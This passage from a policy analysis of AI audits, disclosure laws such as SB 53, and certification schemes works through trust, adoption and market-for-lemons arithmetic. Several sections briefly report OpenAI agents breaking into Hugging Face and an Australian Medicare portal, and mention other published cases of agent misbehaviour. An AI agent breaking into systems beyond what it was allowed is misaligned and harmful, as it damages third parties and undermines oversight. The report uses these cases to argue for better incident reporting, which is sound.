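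In 64% of cases, the account did not make clear what had happened to the commitment. It left out 30% of the changes altogether, and for another 34% it mentioned the commitment, or the general type of commitment, without making the change clear. For example, Larch's developer might replace "we will run six tests before each release" with "we may run tests" and announce that it had "updated its approach to testing".

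Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to announce 70% of these clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The same difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions that allowed the comparison. Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain why developers were less likely to announce the unfavourable changes clearly.

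The exact figures deserve some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, but no second person coded the commitments independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if one part became weaker and another became stronger, which raises the three-quarters figure. Some of the frameworks predate SB 53, so the study can't show whether the law made revisions clearer or more obscure.

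SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu recommends adding that requirement. Anthropic already publishes a copy of each new version of its main framework with every change marked. But it has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so outsiders cannot check that document's list of changes. The study still supports disclosure, because Zhu could not have counted the changes if the developers had kept their frameworks private.

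SB 53's incident reporting worked less well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

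Supporters of a disclosure-first approach could say that policymakers learned from evidence and acted on it, as intended. But the most important evidence of the year didn't come from a report the law required. Singer and colleagues now want California to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

ARI expects enforcement of SB 53 to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic check on compliance. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. An engineer outside that group who knows a system card is false has less reason to speak up.

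### Labels on AI systems

Few experiments have tested whether a label or certificate changes people's trust in AI, and the results conflict. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. People said they would trust the AI more and be more willing to use it if it had a certification label, especially when the stakes were high.

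In their online experiment, *In Seal We Trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that a seal had no general effect on trust. It increased trust only among people who trusted the organisation that issued it. Participants also preferred seals based on independent verification to the other kinds but understood them least, which suggests that AI audits would face the same expectations gap as financial audits.

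Both results may be right, because a label from a respected body probably works better than one from an unknown body. But both studies measured whether people trusted an AI system more, not whether the extra trust was deserved. If a seal makes people equally confident in Larch and Alder, it promotes both but doesn't help people judge how much trust each deserves.

A better experiment would give pharmacists real letters from both models and show an audit summary to a randomly chosen group of them. Researchers would measure how many wrong doses each pharmacist caught and how long the checking took. A good summary should lead pharmacists to check Alder's letters more closely and spend less time on Larch's. If it made them check both less carefully, it would do harm even if they said they found it helpful.

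### The confidential federal tests

It is hard to decide how much to publish about the federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models before release, because some secrecy is clearly justified. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and terrorists might learn which questions are worth asking.

In a letter of 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories accepted that some parts of the framework might have to stay confidential, but argued that the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They worried that showing the rules only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress would be writing AI laws without knowing how the existing reviews work. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans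 for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

They also wrote that the framework gives the government power to deny or restrict public access to a model. The framework is voluntary, so any such power may be informal, but outsiders can't know without seeing the rules.

Suppose Larch's developer announces that the government has reviewed the model. The hospital can't tell whether officials tested it for a month or an afternoon, or whether they would have objected to a bad result. The hospital's safest response is to give the announcement almost no weight, which wastes any good work the testers did.

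The government could publish the kinds of risk it tests for, the minimum length of a review, who makes the decision and what happens when a model does badly. It could keep the questions, the detailed results and any intelligence secret. An independent inspector with security clearance could then report each year on whether officials had followed the published rules. Attackers would learn little from this, and a hospital would know what a review means.

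### The Medicare breach

The second hard case concerns timing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government wasn't told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

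If the breach had been published immediately, other attackers might have used the same weakness before anyone repaired it. That risk was a reason to delay telling the public, but the portal's owner had to be told before officials could repair the weakness or look for stolen records. A sensible rule would require a developer to tell the affected organisation within hours of discovering a break-in, regulators within days, and the public once the weakness is repaired or after a fixed period, whichever comes first.

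The American state laws probably wouldn't have helped. They require reports only of critical safety incidents, and California had decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below its threshold. The reports also go to state agencies, which would not necessarily have told the Australian government. An auditor could test a developer's conduct more directly by checking when the developer told the affected outsider about each such incident in its log.

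By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month. A company that has published none may have better-behaved agents, or it may have searched less thoroughly or kept quiet about what it found. If customers punish every admission, developers will respond much as the heart surgeons did and avoid making them. Readers could compare two developers' incident counts fairly if an auditor confirmed that both developers' logs were complete.

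### Opinion polls

Americans were wary of AI in 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) drew that conclusion from five surveys. One of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

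People can hold these views and still rely on AI. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that it gained 1.2 billion users in three years. Someone who fears what AI will do to the world may still let it write an important letter without checking the result. Pollsters usually ask about AI in general, while a hospital has to decide how far to trust a specific model with a specific task.

Polls can't yet show whether audits affect trust, because hardly anyone has read an audit of a frontier developer and the first Illinois reports aren't due until 2028 at the earliest. Pollsters could ask whether people would trust AI more if independent experts audited it, but the answers would mostly show whether people like the idea. Even polls taken just before and after the first reports would partly reflect other AI news from that month.

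If trust in Larch's developer fell from 40% to 30% after a critical audit, the audit would still have succeeded if the faults were real and customers started checking the developer's work, though the developer would probably call it a failure. To judge whether such an audit succeeded, researchers would have to compare people's trust in each developer with how reliable its products turned out to be.

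## How audits affect deployment and adoption

Evidence about trust can't settle whether audits lead more people to use AI, as their supporters often claim. A hospital's managers could trust an AI system completely and still not buy it because they have no money or no use for it, or they could distrust it and buy it anyway to keep up with other hospitals.

Audits could affect two separate decisions. A developer decides whether to deploy a model, either by releasing it or by using it inside the company. A firm, public body or individual then decides whether to adopt it. Suppose an audit delays a model's release by six weeks but saves a hospital four months of its own checks. The hospital would start using the model sooner, even though it was released later.

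Some adopters take on more obligations than others. A person can try a free chatbot in a minute and drop it the next day. A firm has to sign a contract, connect the model to its records and answer to its customers. A public body must also follow purchasing rules and may have to defend its choice in court.

Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would increase adoption by giving investors and buyers well-founded confidence. This is true only if buyers now hold back because they lack reliable information, audits supply that information, buyers understand and use it, and the gain exceeds the cost.

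An audit could save buyers a lot of money because many of them can share it. If 500 hospitals would each spend $40,000 testing Larch, an audit that replaces half of that work would save them $10 million in total, far more than the cost of a $1 million audit. Each hospital would still have to test Larch on its own records. Brundage and colleagues add that a buyer could use an audit to show a court that it had taken reasonable care. But a hospital that ignored a warning in the report would look worse than one that never had a report.

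### A market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a lack of information can destroy a market. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

Suppose 100 vendors sell software that drafts discharge letters, and half of them are careful. A careful vendor's product is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs $70,000 to supply. A careless vendor's product is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. The careful vendors can't cover their costs, so they leave the market, and hospitals can buy only from careless vendors.

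Suppose an audit costs $600,000 a year and reliably identifies careful vendors. For a careful vendor with 100 hospitals, the audit raises the cost per hospital by $6,000, from $70,000 to $76,000. Hospitals will pay up to $100,000 for a product they know is good, so the audit makes it possible for the vendor to sell to them at a profit.

In economics, a signal is a costly act that reveals quality. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a signal works when it costs good sellers less than bad ones. In this example, a careless vendor with 100 hospitals would earn $1 million a year without the audit and $8.4 million if it passed, so the fee would deter it only if it expected to fail. If a lenient auditor passed everyone, hospitals would go back to offering $60,000, and careful vendors would still have to pay the audit fee.

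Audits can also shut small firms out of a market. Suppose 80 of the 100 vendors are careful, so the average product is worth $84,000 and careful vendors make a profit without any audits. Sixty of the careful vendors are large, with 100 hospitals each, and 20 are small, with 10 hospitals each. The large ones buy audits because audits let them charge more. That leaves 40 unaudited vendors, half of them careless, and hospitals will pay those vendors at most $60,000.

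| Careful vendor | Yearly profit if nobody has an audit | Yearly profit with an audit | Without an audit, once the large vendors have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 100 hospitals | $1.4 million | $2.4 million | Hospitals offer less than its costs |
| Small, 10 hospitals | $140,000 | A loss of $300,000 | Hospitals offer less than its costs |

Small vendors have to leave the hospital market because a vendor needs more than 20 hospital customers to recover the cost of a $600,000 audit. This happens even though their software has not become worse and no law requires an audit. If a narrower audit cost $100,000, small vendors could afford it and stay.

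### What keeps firms from using AI

Akerlof's argument applies only if buyers are holding back because they can't judge quality, and many have other reasons. *Management practices and the adoption of technology and artificial intelligence in UK firms* (Office for National Statistics, 2025) found that 39% of firms had difficulty identifying a use for AI, while cost was a barrier for 21% and a lack of skills for 16%. An audit of Larch wouldn't help a firm that has no use for it. But the answers date from 2023, and many of these firms have probably found a use since.

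In McKinsey's 2025 survey *The State of AI*, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, and nearly a third reported harm from inaccurate results. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents aren't typical of all firms. Still, the survey suggests that many large organisations have started using AI despite unreliable results, though these may have kept some from relying on it for important work.

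The strongest evidence against the claim is that AI gained more than a billion users without audits, which shows that audits are not necessary for mass adoption. As late as January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist.

Most people can judge a chatbot by using it, so they have less need for an audit. If it writes a dull e-mail, they rewrite the e-mail. The buyers in Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" have to pay before they know what they are getting, while a chatbot's users can usually try it free. Large developers also have reputations to protect, which partly replace an audit. Supporters of audits have a stronger case when a mistake is serious and hard to see, because trying the product and trusting the developer's reputation don't help much then. They can also argue that even more people would have used AI if auditors had checked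 it, but nobody can observe that alternative.

### Lenders and downloads

The best evidence that buyers use audited information comes from bank loans. US law doesn't require most private companies to hire an auditor, so researchers can compare audited firms with unaudited ones. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) used a large database of private firms to make this comparison and found that audited firms paid interest rates about 0.69 percentage points lower. Lenders also gave more weight to audited figures when they set the rate, which made sense because audited earnings better predicted the firms' future cash flows.

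The lower interest rate would save $69,000 a year for a firm that borrows $10 million and $6,900 for one that borrows $1 million. These savings would cover a $30,000 audit only for firms that borrow more than about $4.3 million, so small firms are again at a disadvantage.

Part of the difference in rates may arise because firms choose whether to have an audit, and well-run firms may be both more willing to have one and safer to lend to. The comparison is also too favorable to AI audits, because bankers read accounts for a living, the accounts follow common rules, and lenders eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay. A hospital reading its first AI audit report has none of these advantages.

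The closest experiment on AI itself tested model cards, short documents in which developers describe their models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) chose 42 popular Hugging Face models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card of roughly 600 words for each model, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that didn't get new cards.

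| Cards added | Models | Change in downloads | Change for the comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | 2.2% rise, not clearly different from zero | 2.4% rise |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | 29.0% rise, plausibly between 10.6% and 47.5% | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first group. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. With so few models, chance or a few unusual models could explain much of the large rise in the second group.

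Even if model cards do raise downloads, the reason may have little to do with trust. A good card explains how to install and run a model, and people are more likely to download software they know how to use. The experiment also tested disclosure rather than auditing, because nobody independent had checked the cards.

The same study does show that auditors could supply information buyers don't now get. Among 32,111 existing cards, 74.3% had a section on training but only 17.4% had one on the model's limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability (how a model reaches its results). Developers appear more willing to describe how they built a model than what might go wrong with it. An auditor could provide the missing information only if the audit's criteria cover what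 the buyer wants to know.

### Managers who read about regulation

Critics can cite an experiment in which reading about regulation made managers less willing to use AI. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 1,000 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail. They randomly assigned some to read about one of four kinds of regulation: a proposed general law on algorithms, the work of their own industry's regulator, existing law such as negligence and civil rights, or California's privacy law. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year.

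Managers who read about the general AI law named about 16% fewer processes in which they would use AI. The average was 3.4 processes, so the fall was roughly half a process per firm, according to the researchers' Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* All four texts about regulation lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI, and the effect was stronger in firms with revenue below $10 million. The texts also made managers consider safety more important. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues later published the work in a law and economics journal as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024).

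After reading about the general law, managers would also shift about three percentage points of an AI budget into planning their AI strategy, mostly by cutting staff training and purchases from outside suppliers. Small firms that spend money working out the rules have less left to spend on AI.

The experiment provides better evidence about the burden of rules than about audits. No manager chose between an audited product and an unaudited one, and the researchers recorded intentions rather than purchases. The managers also answered in 2019 or earlier, before chatbots made AI familiar.

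Managers in the experiment became more cautious when they read about laws that already applied to them, so uncertainty may have worried them as much as new duties. The Brookings summary suggests that outside examinations could reduce that uncertainty, which could help the case for audits. That suggestion is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### High-stakes buyers

Audits are more likely to increase adoption in hospitals than among people who use AI to write e-mails. A hospital may not discover a wrong dose for weeks, and the mistake harms the patient more than the hospital that bought the system. Managers therefore can't safely learn how good Larch is by trying it on 1,000 patients.

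History gives this view some support. Brundage and colleagues note that leaders of the American aviation industry, who had their own money at stake, campaigned for the safety law of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes couldn't reach their full commercial potential without it. But that law imposed compulsory government rules, so it is weak evidence for voluntary private audits. Makers of electrical goods have also long paid Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, since some buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark.

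A scandal at one company can also frighten buyers away from all the others. Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the contaminated milk sold in China in 2008, which caused years of distrust. They conclude that audits build the most confidence when the whole industry takes part. If so, a careful developer that pays for an audit gets only part of the benefit, because a scandal at a careless rival can still drive buyers away from both.

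There is little evidence on AI in different sectors. In the managers' experiment, information about regulation reduced planned use of AI in healthcare and retail but not in transport. High stakes alone can't explain that pattern, because a mistake by a self-driving lorry is at least as dangerous as one by a shop's AI system.

High-stakes buyers also need an audit that covers their intended use. An Illinois audit concerns catastrophes rather than discharge letters, so if it led managers to buy Larch, adoption would rise for a reason unrelated to how they would use it.

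### Insurers and purchasing departments

Few buyers will read a long audit report, but an insurer or a purchasing department can read it for them. Suppose an insurer covers a hospital software vendor for losses of up to $10 million, and expects a 2% yearly chance of a full claim if the vendor is unaudited and 1% if it is audited. Its expected yearly payout is $200,000 without an audit and $100,000 with one. It could offer the audited vendor a discount of up to $100,000, which would cover a cheap audit but not one costing $600,000.

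Miles Brundage led the work on the assurance levels and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI. He expects insurers to be especially important. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that he thinks insurance moves fast and that insurers could demand audits before covering AI companies or firms that rely heavily on AI.

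Insurers may move more slowly here, because they need records of past losses to know whether audited vendors are safer. They also rely on their customers not all having accidents at the same time. If an update to Larch causes wrong doses at 500 hospitals on the same day, the insurer could face 500 claims. An audit might make this less likely, but the hospitals would still be relying on the same model.

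Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI-related harm from coverage, so that firms know which risks they bear themselves. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. This seems right, and it means insurers are more likely to prompt audits of hospital software than of a developer's secret training runs.

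Purchasing rules are more direct. Governments could refuse to buy AI for health or defence unless an accredited auditor has examined it at a stated level of assurance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A large health service could create demand for audits very quickly this way. But these rules don't affect developers that sell nothing to governments. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise releasing products.

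A purchasing rule, such as one requiring a health service to buy only audited models, would also make the effect of audits hard to measure. Every model the service bought would have an audit, whether or not the audits had produced useful information.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Companies can already buy certificates for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

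The product combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. Business customers often ask software suppliers for one, but it wasn't designed for the risks specific to AI agents. AIUC-1 includes technical tests, which Desai, whose firm Schellman audits against the standard, says are repeated every quarter. Quarterly testing is better than a yearly certificate, though a vendor can change an agent many times in three months.

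Marketing for AIUC-1 emphasises adoption. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the standard as "designed to unlock enterprise adoption", and Schellman says it addresses problems such as purchases slowed by each buyer doing its own risk assessment. Replacing 50 customers' questionnaires with one certificate could save time, but neither organisation has published figures showing that certified vendors sell more or close sales sooner.

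In November, the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The category is so narrow that being first means little. BlackLine evidently expects customers to care about the certificate, which is weak evidence that some do.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors who apply it and has an interest in the insurance built on it. An insurer that has to pay claims has a good reason to keep its standard strict, but a company that earns money from certificates has a reason to make them easy to get. Buyers should therefore ask AIUC how much it would lose if a certified agent failed.

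The AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). A buyer who compares certificates from 2026 and 2028 may need to check whether the auditors applied the same criteria.

### Late releases and missing products

Delaying a release is expensive because AI developers replace their models so quickly. If a developer replaces a model after six months, an audit that delays its release by six weeks uses up almost a quarter of the model's time on sale. Auditors can reduce the delay by starting during training and leaving only the checks on the final version for the end. A delay also does some good if the auditor finds a problem worth fixing.

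Companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules. In 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features in the European Union and blamed competition law. Meta withheld an AI model that could process images from the EU market and blamed unpredictable regulation. Neither company was objecting to an audit, and both had an interest in making European rules look burdensome. Opponents of AI regulation nevertheless often cite such cases.

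Audits could drive AI products out of small markets. Suppose Larch, an AI product used in hospitals, earns its developer $500,000 a year in a country that requires its own $600,000 audit. The developer would leave, and hospitals there would lose a product that auditors elsewhere had already examined. Governments could avoid this by accepting one another's audits where the criteria match.

The burden on small firms is the most serious drawback of audits because it can weaken competition for years. Most of the research on privacy laws that Lee and colleagues cite found that such laws slowed technology adoption and reduced innovation. Desai, who would profit from more audits, also warns that smaller developers may not be able to afford them. The Illinois law avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only of large developers. But insurers and purchasing departments have no such threshold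 and might demand the same certificate from a company with 12 employees as from Google.

### Interested parties and a missing experiment

Many of the people who say audits raise adoption would earn money from them. Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing AI assurance services, which Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* describes as a significant new source of revenue. PwC UK (2025) promised at launch that its service would give businesses "trust and confidence".

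AVERI doesn't sell audits, but some of its donors have a stake in them. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, and that no donor provides a majority of the money. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Developers who warn about the cost of audits have the opposite interest, since they would pay for the audits and suffer from bad ones.

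These interests would matter less if there were good evidence, but no published studies appear to compare sales of similar AI products with and without an audit. The Illinois audits won't easily provide that evidence, because they will cover every large developer from about the same date, leaving no similar group of unaudited developers for comparison.

A government could test whether audits affect AI adoption by paying for audits of small vendors. Suppose 60 vendors of hospital software apply and there is money for 30. Officials could choose the 30 by lottery, publish the audit reports, and follow all 60 vendors' sales for two years. They would also have to record how much AI the hospitals used in total, because audited vendors might gain customers only by taking them from the others.
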